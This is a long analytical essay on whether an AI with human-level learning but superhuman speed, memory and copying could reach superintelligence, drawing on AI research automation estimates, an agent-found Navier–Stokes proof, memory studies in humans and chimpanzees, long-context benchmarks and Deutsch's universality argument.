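*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied a closer equivalent of the exchange between speed and better thinking, using Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. During training it learns which moves look promising, and during play it uses this knowledge to guide a search through possible continuations. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the result, Elo ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of that compute added the same number of points. The gain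 per doubling was the same on small and large boards.

Jones also found a simple relationship between computation during training and computation during play, in which a program with less training could make up for it by searching longer. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, and suggested that this happens because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

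Jones suggested that each Hex player might have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. A player with twice its opponent's computation would then win two games in three, and one with a thousand times as much would win 99.9% of them. This supports the argument's second step, at least for Hex. But a Hex program can work out exactly where every move leads. A lawyer who thinks ahead has to guess how a judge will react, and further thought may only add more guesses that depend on the first.

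The speed needed to replace good judgement also depends on how many steps ahead a problem requires planning. Suppose an average planner has to consider four options at each step, while an excellent planner sees at once that two of them are hopeless. For a plan of ten steps, the average planner faces about a million sequences and the excellent one about a thousand, so the average planner has to be a thousand times faster to keep up. For 20 steps, it has to be a million times faster, and for 30 steps a billion times. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, and that most breakthroughs came from ways of searching less.

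Many real problems are easier than this illustration, because a planner can often break a long plan into parts. If the 30 steps form three independent stages of ten, and the planner can check each stage before going on, a thousandfold speed advantage is enough again. Speed can therefore replace judgement best when a problem breaks into short pieces and mistakes show up early, and worst when the whole plan has to be right and mistakes show up only at the end.

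### Companies with slower and faster researchers

Nobody has run a laboratory whose staff think 50 times faster than people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate its output by starting with the opposite case, a company whose staff have much less time than usual. They compare three imaginary AI companies that use the same total amount of computing.

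| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

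AutomatedCorp represents a company that has handed its research to AI systems that think 50 times faster than people, so they can do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to achieve what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If having fewer, slower researchers slows progress that much, he argues, having more, faster ones should speed it up by a similar amount. He expects AutomatedCorp to improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

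Greenblatt's estimate allows for parallel work, with an exponent of 0.7 for the increase from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 to 200,000, so each increase is worth a factor of about three. Even so, he expects 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and better people to produce only 20 times the progress. On this estimate, speed helps, but with a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up much less than the workforce does.

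One objection is that losing most of a resource may do more harm than gaining much more of it does good. Greenblatt gives the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but would gain little from a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI research is like this, because the computing power available to researchers had grown more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before the essay, and more was still useful. A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the bottleneck might instead be the number of experiments near the largest feasible scale, which had not grown over that period. Greenblatt answered that the fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to its size.

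He also imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than people and wonder whether human speed would help them. They could raise the same doubts, and would apparently be wrong. This is a good reason not to assume that returns happen to run out at human speed. But part of SlowCorp's trouble is that people have organised AI research around projects that take months, which a company with one week would have to abandon. A company that gets 50 years would not gain a matching benefit.

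The quality of the staff is the most important detail for the combined system. AutomatedCorp's researchers match the best in the world, and Greenblatt assumes they are varied enough to find the best ideas. Two hundred thousand copies of a gifted student would have the speed and numbers but neither of these advantages.

### Learning every job at once

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has described a route to superintelligence that doesn't require fast thinking. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that the main weakness of language models was their failure to improve with practice. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. The models lacked *continual learning*, the ability to learn from experience after training and retain what they learn.

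Patel supposed that someone had solved this problem. Companies would put copies of the system into every kind of job, and each copy would learn at work as an employee does. Unlike employees, the copies could combine what they had learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice without further progress in algorithms.

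A thousand copies in a thousand law firms would gain a thousand years of legal experience in one year, even at human speed. Copying also avoids some of the waiting for results, because a thousand copies can see a thousand lawsuits end in the time a lawyer sees one, though they can't make any lawsuit end sooner. It doesn't help with questions that take decades to answer, such as whether a pension scheme was well designed.

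Patel discussed a similar picture with Ilya Sutskever in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). Sutskever said that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and depend on continual learning. He described a future system as "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that the instances would merge what they had learned. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was very possible but hard to predict, since the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He called the student superintelligent before it had learned any job, so he may have been referring to superior learning ability rather than to the combined system.

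In a reply below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. He expected AI companies to be using 10²⁷ for a single training run soon, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a machine learned as much from each experience as the best humans do, and used no more computation than a brain, such a run would produce a vastly superhuman system almost immediately. He concluded that machines would either learn less from each experience or need more computation to learn from it. In the second case, pooled learning would still work, but the rise to superintelligence might be slower.

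Combining what the copies have learned is an unsolved problem. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour, but added that minds can swap memories only if they store them in the same format, as copies of one program do at first. Genewein and colleagues note that such copies can also share raw learning signals, by averaging the small changes that each copy's experience would make to the network. This is easiest while the copies are nearly identical. After a year in different jobs, they may have learned things that conflict. If a copy in one office has learned to be blunt with clients and a copy in another to be tactful, their average may suit neither office.

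Copies could exchange recordings of their work, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. A recording of an operation might not show what the surgeon noticed before changing course. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) relays an idea from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents go out to work and a central "hive mind" model periodically absorbs what they have learned. In the same piece, Patel expected companies to solve continual learning gradually and copy each other's advances, so he did not expect the first company to make a breakthrough to see runaway gains.

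Copies also have the same blind spots. Suppose each copy has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 10,000 copies succeeds is then 63%. But if this kind of mind never considers the right approach, no number of copies will find the solution. Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups partly to the differences between their members, and say it is an open question how far a group of near-identical AI systems can benefit in the same way. Working in different jobs would make the copies more varied, but merging everything they learn would make them alike again.

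### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model had found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took a further 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

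The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while they worked on the problem. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, close to the speed of the A100 in the earlier calculation and perhaps 16 times as fast as a person types. Writing speed is a crude measure of thinking speed, but it suggests that the agents did around 7,000 working years of thinking. But no chain of reasoning could have lasted longer than 88 hours, even if the agents passed it from one to another. At 16 times human speed, 88 hours is equivalent to about eight months of full-time work. OpenAI's result is therefore much better evidence for the power of copying than for that of extreme speed.

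OpenAI also used nearly 100 agents to solve an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. This took about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 agent-hours for the Navier–Stokes proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million, which is a low price for 7,000 years of skilled work.

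Mathematics is ideal for this approach because there are no experiments to wait for, agents can work on separate parts of a proof, and a computer can detect every error. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, which is a way of making copies less alike. They used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. After the agents solved the Euler problem, the staff gave them that solution and moved more of them to Navier–Stokes.

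The case also doesn't show how much of the result came from copying and how much from better thinking. OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version during the project. A better test of the argument's second step would be to give a weaker model the same 10,000 agents and 88 hours, or perhaps much more time.

A dispute over credit bears on whether the agents found the approach themselves. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing blow-ups driven by an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used this approach, with AI's help, to solve a forced version of the Euler problem. OpenAI began its project after hearing a rumour that it later connected with their work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that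 an OpenAI researcher would not say whether the model's training had involved user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

OpenAI says it assigned the forced and unforced versions of the problem to different groups of agents because the official statement includes both. If this is how the agents came to the forced approach, broad search replaced a mathematician's judgement about which version is worth attacking. If the idea reached the model from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the copies carried out an approach that people had supplied. The Euler result is some evidence that the agents could find an approach themselves, because they solved the version without an outside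 force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done at the time.

The proof solves the problem as officially written, but many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force. Scientific American therefore expected some mathematicians to say the agents had only found a loophole.

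## Memory, and whether it can grow while learning ability stays human-level

The second step of the argument relies on memory as well as speed. A gifted student who learns contract law and then changes career will forget much of it within a few years. The combined system forgets nothing, and may also be able to hold far more of the material in mind at once. The effect of better storage and recall is easier to judge than that of a larger working memory, because a few people remember far more than everyone else without being noticeably cleverer.

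### People who can recall almost any day of their lives

At 34, a woman whom researchers call AJ wrote to a California laboratory about her memory, which she described as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Given a date from her past, she could say what day of the week it was and what she had done. Researchers have since found almost a hundred people with this ability, which they call highly superior autobiographical memory, or HSAM. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies of them in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*.

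*Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues, 2012) was the first group study of people with this kind of memory. The researchers screened 115 people who believed they had it, using telephone quizzes about public events and random dates, and brought eleven of those who passed into the laboratory. On the random dates, the eleven averaged 85%, while ordinary people of similar age averaged 8%. The researchers also asked about events such as the first day at university and checked the answers against diaries, photographs and weather records, and ten of the eleven made no errors.

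On standard laboratory tests, most of this advantage disappeared. The eleven were much better at matching names to unfamiliar faces, but no better at learning pairs of words. They were slightly better at repeating strings of digits, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Several said they turned the digits into dates when the task got difficult.

A later study, *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016), tested how quickly people with HSAM forget. The researchers telephoned 30 people with HSAM and 20 without it, and asked them to describe each day of the past week and the same dates one and ten years earlier. A month later they called again without warning and asked about the week before the first call. Both groups had remembered about the same number of details from the past week, but those with HSAM remembered far more at every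 longer interval. They seem to take in no more than other people but forget less of it. However, participants had only two minutes to describe each day, and almost everyone had more to say, so the limit may have hidden a difference in how much the groups remembered from the past week. People with stronger obsessive tendencies also gave more consistent accounts, so constantly going over the past may be part of the explanation.

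People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) are mostly ordinary in their other abilities. Talbot and colleagues found that they generally had normal intelligence, though one man was in the 90th percentile, and were no better than others at creative or critical thinking. *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, from the Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory, summarises a 2017 study that tested attention, verbal fluency, visual working memory and other abilities. The study found only modest advantages, in a few tests. People with HSAM are also about as prone to false memories as anyone else.

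So a person can have an extraordinary memory and an ordinary mind. But the people who show this have an extraordinary memory for their own lives. When an experimenter told them stories during a test, they later recalled the stories no better than other people did. They are therefore weak evidence of what a lawyer could do with perfect recall of more than a century of judgments.

### The mnemonist and the chimpanzees

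Solomon Shereshevsky, who performed feats of memory on stage for a living, could remember almost any material. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria worked with him for decades and, as he writes in *The Making of Mind*, could find no limit to how much Shereshevsky remembered or for how long. Every word gave Shereshevsky an image, often with a taste or texture, and he arranged the images along an imaginary street. To recall a list, he imagined walking down the street and looking at the images.

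His unusual mind helped him with some tasks and hindered him with others. When he could picture all the data in a problem, he solved it faster than other people, and he spotted contradictions in stories that the writers had missed. But reading was often hard work. When he read that a man was leaning against a tree, he pictured a wood, then had to start again when he read later in the sentence that the man was looking into a shop window. Poetry was even harder, and he could not grasp abstract ideas such as infinity because he could not picture them.

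Shereshevsky's case doesn't show that remembering everything prevents abstract thought. His trouble with it may have come from his mental images rather than the size of his memory, and people with HSAM don't seem to share it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also complained of omissions and inconsistencies in Luria's book about him. An online discussion, *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, quotes a journalist who learned from a relative that Shereshevsky trained for hours a day before his performances, which suggests that his memory was at least partly a skill.

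Training also matters in the best-known animal case. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), tested three mother chimpanzees and their young on a touchscreen. Numerals appeared briefly before squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The young chimpanzees beat human adults, but the best of them, Ayumu, had practised a great deal and the humans had not practised at all. In Silberberg and Kearns's *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising.

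In another test, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already opened. This is closer to a test of working memory, because the list of opened boxes changes with every choice. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best animals remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. The researchers compared this to how seven-year-old children perform.

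Young chimpanzees may have a real advantage in remembering numerals, but it hasn't made them better learners in general. The review *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) notes that they were worse than humans at imitation and several other cognitive tasks. In an interview with Live Science, Matsuzawa speculated that human ancestors gave up this kind of sharp memory in exchange for abilities such as language. Computer designers may not face that trade-off, since they can add memory chips without removing anything else.

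### What a much larger store would add

These cases make it plausible that storage can grow while learning ability stays the same. They are less useful for estimating how much more storage would help, because nobody has ever remembered the contents of a thousand textbooks and then worked in all the fields they cover.

The most obvious benefit of a larger memory is that the system could combine facts that no single person knows. Someone who knows 100,000 facts can form about five billion pairs of them. A system that knows a thousand times as many, or 100 million, can form a million times as many pairs. If the person needs a second to consider each pair, checking them all would take about 160 years. The system, working a thousand times faster, would need about 160,000 years to check all of its own pairs. The work could be divided perfectly among copies of the system, but finishing in a year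 would take about 160,000 copies.

In practice, neither a person nor a machine would check every pair of facts. A good chemist has some sense of which facts belong together, and remembering a relevant fact at the right moment is more useful than having a complete list of pairs. A larger memory contains more useful combinations and many more useless ones, so its value depends on how well the system can choose between them. That choice takes judgement, which the hypothetical leaves at the human level.

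Stored knowledge can also make working memory more effective. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, let players look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. The master knows thousands of common arrangements and can treat each one as a single item. An experienced lawyer can think "standard indemnity clause" where a student has to keep track of six conditions. The combined system would know the standard patterns of hundreds of fields, so it could fit more into its working memory even if the number of items it could hold stayed at the human level.

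### Working memory and reasoning

Psychologists measure working memory by having people remember items while doing something else, such as keeping a list of letters in mind while checking sums. They measure fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without special knowledge, with puzzles such as finding the missing figure in a pattern. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other.

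In *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) reported correlations of 0.8 or more between the two abilities in four large studies of US Air Force recruits. A correlation of 1 would mean that either score perfectly predicted the other. Later estimates were lower. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005) pooled many studies in *Working Memory and Intelligence* and estimated the correlation between working memory and general intelligence at about 0.48. Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005) objected to how this analysis combined different tests, and estimated the correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning at about 0.72.

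Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. This is a bit less than a quarter on the lower estimate and about half on the higher one. Even at half, people with similar working memories can still reason very differently. But the link between working memory and reasoning is much closer than any that has been found between intelligence and the ability to recall what happened on a particular day years ago.

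A correlation between working memory and reasoning across people doesn't show what would happen if one person's working memory grew, because both abilities might depend on something else, such as control of attention. Training studies try to test this more directly. *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Jaeggi and colleagues, 2008) reported that volunteers' reasoning scores rose after they practised a demanding memory task for up to a few weeks. Many similar studies followed, with mixed results. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 87 publications and found that people improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning compared with control groups that had also received some kind of training.

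The training probably doesn't enlarge working memory much, so this doesn't prove that working memory can grow without affecting reasoning. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised until he could repeat almost 80 digits, mostly by treating them as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters. He had learned a trick for digits, much as the people with HSAM did when they turned digits into dates. Nobody has tested the reasoning of a person whose working memory was made a hundred times larger, as the hypothetical requires.

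### Whether learning can stay the same

If working memory is part of what makes people good at learning, a machine with a vast working memory but only human-level learning ability may not be a coherent idea.

Suppose a doctor has records of 20 findings for each of 30 patients, and a new disease affects only patients who have all three of a particular set of findings. There are 1,140 possible sets of three. The doctor can consider only a few sets at a time and will forget earlier patients, so may need hundreds of patients to see the pattern. A mind that can relate all 600 entries at once might see it in the first 30. It would then have learned the same thing from far fewer examples, so its sample efficiency would be above human level.

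The difficulty also arises with speed and storage. A doctor who kept perfect records could also check the 1,140 sets one after another. At a minute each, this would take 19 hours, which few doctors can spare. At a thousand times human speed, it would take just over a minute. Speed and storage therefore also reduce the number of patients the system needs, because it has time to go back over the records of earlier patients.

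One could reply by stipulating that sample efficiency stays at the human level, as the example of the gifted student did. This is consistent, but it describes an odd machine, which can relate 600 findings when it treats a patient but not when it studies the disease. An engineer who built it would have to stop it from using this ability while learning, when the ability would be most useful.

Another reply is that "human-level" should describe the method of learning, not the result. The system draws the same kinds of inference and makes the same kinds of guess as a person, but it uses more material and goes over it more often. It still counts as human-level if the extra memory lets it learn from fewer examples. This machine is more natural and more capable, but it is no longer clear how it differs from one that learns better than people do. If someone says that human-level learning plus speed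 and memory is enough for superintelligence, and means this version, they are assuming some superhuman learning without saying so.

One could also enlarge only long-term memory and ban endless review of old examples. This version is coherent, but because it amounts to a fast student who never forgets, it is perhaps the least interesting.

How much the choice matters depends on the skill. With the disease, the records contained all the necessary information, and the limit was the doctor's mind. If the disease had no connection to any of the findings, no amount of working memory would help. For skills where people already extract nearly everything the examples contain, the three versions of the system would learn about equally fast.

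There is even an argument that a larger working memory could make a learner worse. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues summarise, points out that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. This forces them to build simplified models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data may not need such abstractions, and may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they think it is unclear whether this is enough.

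### Notebooks and other tools

François Chollet sees much less value in the machine's extra memory. In the March posts that Noahpinion quotes, he grants that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". He also thinks human learning ability is fairly close to the best possible. If he is right on both points, the combined system resembles the many clever people who already have good computers.

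This is fairly convincing for storage and recall. A lawyer with a searchable database doesn't need to memorise judgments. The database is not quite as good as remembering, because the lawyer has to know there is something to search for, whereas a relevant memory can come to mind without a search. Good search software narrows that gap.

Working memory is harder to replace. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects that a person can write 500 variables in a notebook but still has to think about them roughly seven at a time. A pattern that involves all 500 but can't be detected in any group of seven would be "invisible to you, even with perfect external storage".

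The numbers partly support him. At one combination per second, checking every pair among 500 variables would take a day and a half, every set of three eight months, and every set of seven about 47 million years. If the search ran a thousand times faster, the sets of three would take six hours, but the sets of seven would still take 47,000 years. Finding patterns beyond the simplest therefore requires knowing which combinations to check, even for a very fast system.

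But "invisible" is too strong, because a problem can depend on 500 things at once and still break into small steps, given the right method. Suppose a lamp lights only when an even number of 500 switches are on. Nobody could predict the lamp from any seven switches, or even from 499. Yet anyone who knows the rule can check the switches one at a time, remembering only whether the number on so far is odd or even.

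People can't notice such a rule by inspection, and a larger working memory wouldn't automatically let them. A beginner can see all 32 chess pieces at once and still miss a checkmate. To benefit from holding 500 variables in mind, the system would also have to learn to recognise which relationships among them matter.

### AlphaFold as a test case

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and each part of the chain can affect where the others end up. Biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, using supercomputers. Towell argues that they failed because the problem doesn't fit into human working memory and can't be broken into pieces that do, whereas AlphaFold holds the whole network of interactions at once.

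This is right that the biologists couldn't see the answer, since nobody can look at a sequence of 300 amino acids and picture the fold. It is less accurate about how AlphaFold works. The 2021 version keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain, or 90,000 entries for a protein of this length. It revises each entry by comparing it with those for a third position, a little like checking that three distances can form a triangle. One pass over the table takes about 27 million of these comparisons, and the program makes dozens of passes. Each comparison is a small calculation, so a person with paper, a calculator and an enormous amount of time could do all of them.

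AlphaFold therefore does break the problem into small pieces. It succeeds because it can do a huge number of small calculations and combine them, and because training taught it which calculations to do. That training required well over a hundred thousand protein structures that experimenters had already worked out. AlphaFold also used biologists' earlier discovery that when two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from different species shows which parts are likely to be close together.

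AlphaFold is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the combined system. It learned one subject from a mass of examples and can't learn another without retraining, so it isn't a human-level learner with a larger working memory. It is also an odd counterexample to Chollet, since biologists use it as the kind of external tool he had in mind. They can't follow its reasoning, as Towell says, but they can check many of its answers by experiment.

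Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a tool. If people can use anything they can build, they share every advantage of AlphaFold, and eventually those of the combined system. If tools include only things like notebooks and calculators, Chollet's claim is more interesting but harder to defend.

### Cloud laws

Noah Smith takes the more demanding reading. In July 2026 he argued on Noahpinion that the world may contain "cloud laws", regularities that people could exploit but that are too complex and diffuse for anyone to intuit or explain. These would lie between simple physical laws and chaotic systems, which are unpredictable because tiny measurement errors grow so fast. Smith suggests that economics, plasma and turbulence might contain some cloud laws.

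If so, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older computing tools could do the same science as AI. Each person can grasp only a limited pattern, and has to simplify it further to explain it to a colleague. A thousand researchers may together have all the data needed to find a cloud law, but none of them can notice it. A computer could work with the whole pattern without having to simplify it for conversation.

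Smith's favourite example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for rules that would let a machine talk like a person, with little success, and then language models learned to do it from vast amounts of text. But a four-year-old has also mastered most of the regularities that the linguists couldn't write down, with a small working memory and a tiny fraction of the text. The child can't explain the rules, so language is a good example of a law that people can't state, but not of one that a human learner can't acquire.

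It also isn't clear that a cloud law requires working memory, although Smith describes it that way. A language model learns grammar in training, before anyone types a word, so its command of grammar is more like long-term memory or a skill. Towell similarly thinks that the unconscious part of the human mind detects patterns too complex for conscious thought and passes them on as hunches. For example, an experienced mechanic may know that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why.

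A regularity with hundreds of interacting causes usually takes many observations to identify, and a learner with human sample efficiency needs at least as many as a person would. Perfect memory would let the combined system collect them over a longer period, and copies could watch many factories or economies at once. This would suit industrial know-how such as Smith's example of the German company Zeiss, which makes exceptionally smooth mirrors using countless small tricks that its employees know collectively but no one knows in full. A system that recorded everything they did could learn all the tricks together. Memory and copies would help less with the business cycle, because the number of recessions to learn from is limited.

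So far, cloud laws are a conjecture. AlphaFold might be an early example, since no short formula gives the shape of a protein. If there are many more cloud laws, superhuman memory is worth much more than Chollet allows.

### Accepting a long text and using it

Language models offer a rough way to study a larger working memory, because developers can increase the amount of text a model handles without making it a better learner in other respects. A model's context window is the text it can consult while it writes. Like a notebook, it contains the exact words, and like working memory, it lets the model relate any part to any other. Current models can take in several books in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues note, but making good use of that text is harder.

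Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, hid one fact in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with that fact. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semperoper, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the Semperoper is in Dresden and connect this with the right sentence. All the models tested could accept at least 128,000 tokens, roughly a 300-page book, but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half as well as they did on short texts.

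The same year, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models for *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma. They found that performance became less reliable as the text got longer, even when the task stayed equally simple. In one test, the models had to copy out a long row of identical words with one different word somewhere in it, which a person with a pencil would not find difficult. The models made more mistakes as the row grew.

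Models have improved since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76% on a test with about a million tokens of conversation. The conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third poem on a given subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had scored 18.5%.

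This test mainly measures recall. The model has to find the right poem among similar ones, but it doesn't have to combine information from all eight. A model could score 100% on finding passages and still miss that three clauses of a contract together cancel a guarantee that none of them seems to affect on its own. A better test of working memory would increase the number of clauses the model has to combine while keeping the contract the same length.

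## Whether a mind could learn better than humans, not only faster

Suppose the combined system spends the equivalent of a thousand years thinking about a physics problem and still hasn't solved it. It may just need more time, or the solution may depend on a kind of thinking that a human-level learner never does. If it depends on that kind of thinking, more speed and memory won't help, and the second step of the argument fails for that problem. How often this would happen depends on whether a mind could learn and reason much better than people do, or whether people already do both about as well as anything can.

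### The fast dog

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At the combined system's speed, the dog would live those thousand years in one year. By the end, it would probably know its garden extremely well but still not understand geometry.

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives the example of a dog stuck in a bush. The dog shakes itself until it comes free. It has no concept of briefly making its position worse in order to get out. A faster dog would start shaking sooner, but that wouldn't help if the only way out was to push further in first.

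Members of an internet mailing list argued about the same question a few years after Vinge. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. Sandberg (1997) replied that finding good solutions is a different ability from solving many problems in a given time. He wrote that speed increases only the number of problems solved, so an uploaded dog would still be a dog even if it lived for millennia.

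The programmer Hal Finney (1997) argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. He had proposed a test in which an average person would get unlimited time to solve some hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society. Time could replace talent at that level if the person eventually solved nearly all of them, but not if they solved a few more each day and then got stuck for good.

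In a related doubt, Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. The combined system would experience that much time within a few calendar years. If Vinge was right, its later centuries of study would add much less than its early ones, even though it forgets nothing.

Bostrom later wrote that no speed-up could make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Allsop (1998) objected that the molecules on the early Earth were less intelligent than any dog, yet they eventually produced dogs and people. This is true, but evolution did this by changing the creatures, whereas a sped-up dog keeps the same brain. The combined system's ability to learn is also fixed, but unlike the dog it can write, build tools and do research on better minds, so it may find a way around its own limits.

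### From animals to minds above ours

Bostrom's case for minds better than ours starts with the capabilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. In his 2014 book, he attributes humanity's dominant position to these capabilities, and warns that our fate could depend on machines as the gorillas' fate now depends on us. A quality superintelligence would, in turn, have capabilities that human brains lack.

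The step from apes to people seems to have been small in biological terms. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, getting from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees took about fifty million years and major changes to several brain structures, while getting from chimpanzees to humans took about five million years and very minor changes. The difference between an average person and Einstein required no evolution, only ordinary variation. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If such modest changes led to science and cities, some further change could probably lead to something comparable.

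A weakness of this inference is that it compares human minds only with less capable ones. The comparisons show that the step from apes to humans took little change, but that step may still have been the last. Calculating machines did reach a last step of this kind. A machine that adds and multiplies can do more than one that only adds, but once a machine is fully programmable, no later computer can calculate anything it couldn't, given enough time and memory. If human thought is like the programmable computer, no mind will ever surpass ours in the way ours surpasses an ape's.

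In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says that someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew then. He says the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people today. The gap between them and us comes from five centuries of accumulated knowledge, and the combined system could accumulate knowledge too. The example therefore shows that a mind can get far ahead of others without learning any better than they do.

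### Deutsch's argument that minds differ only in speed and memory

Deutsch thinks that human thought is like the programmable computer. He regards people as *universal explainers*, able in principle to create and understand any explanation there is. In the interview, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, unless it runs out of time or memory.
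2. Any other mind is also a computer running a program. If it has special hardware for some insight or feeling, that hardware can only compute signals, and an artificial device could compute the same signals for a human brain.
3. So another mind's hardware can put it ahead of people only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory to their own minds, using whatever technology gave the other mind its advantage.

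It follows that people can come to understand anything that any other mind can. Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens may understand things as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. If Deutsch is right, the only things a superintelligence could have that the combined system lacks are more speed, more memory, and programs that the system could learn.

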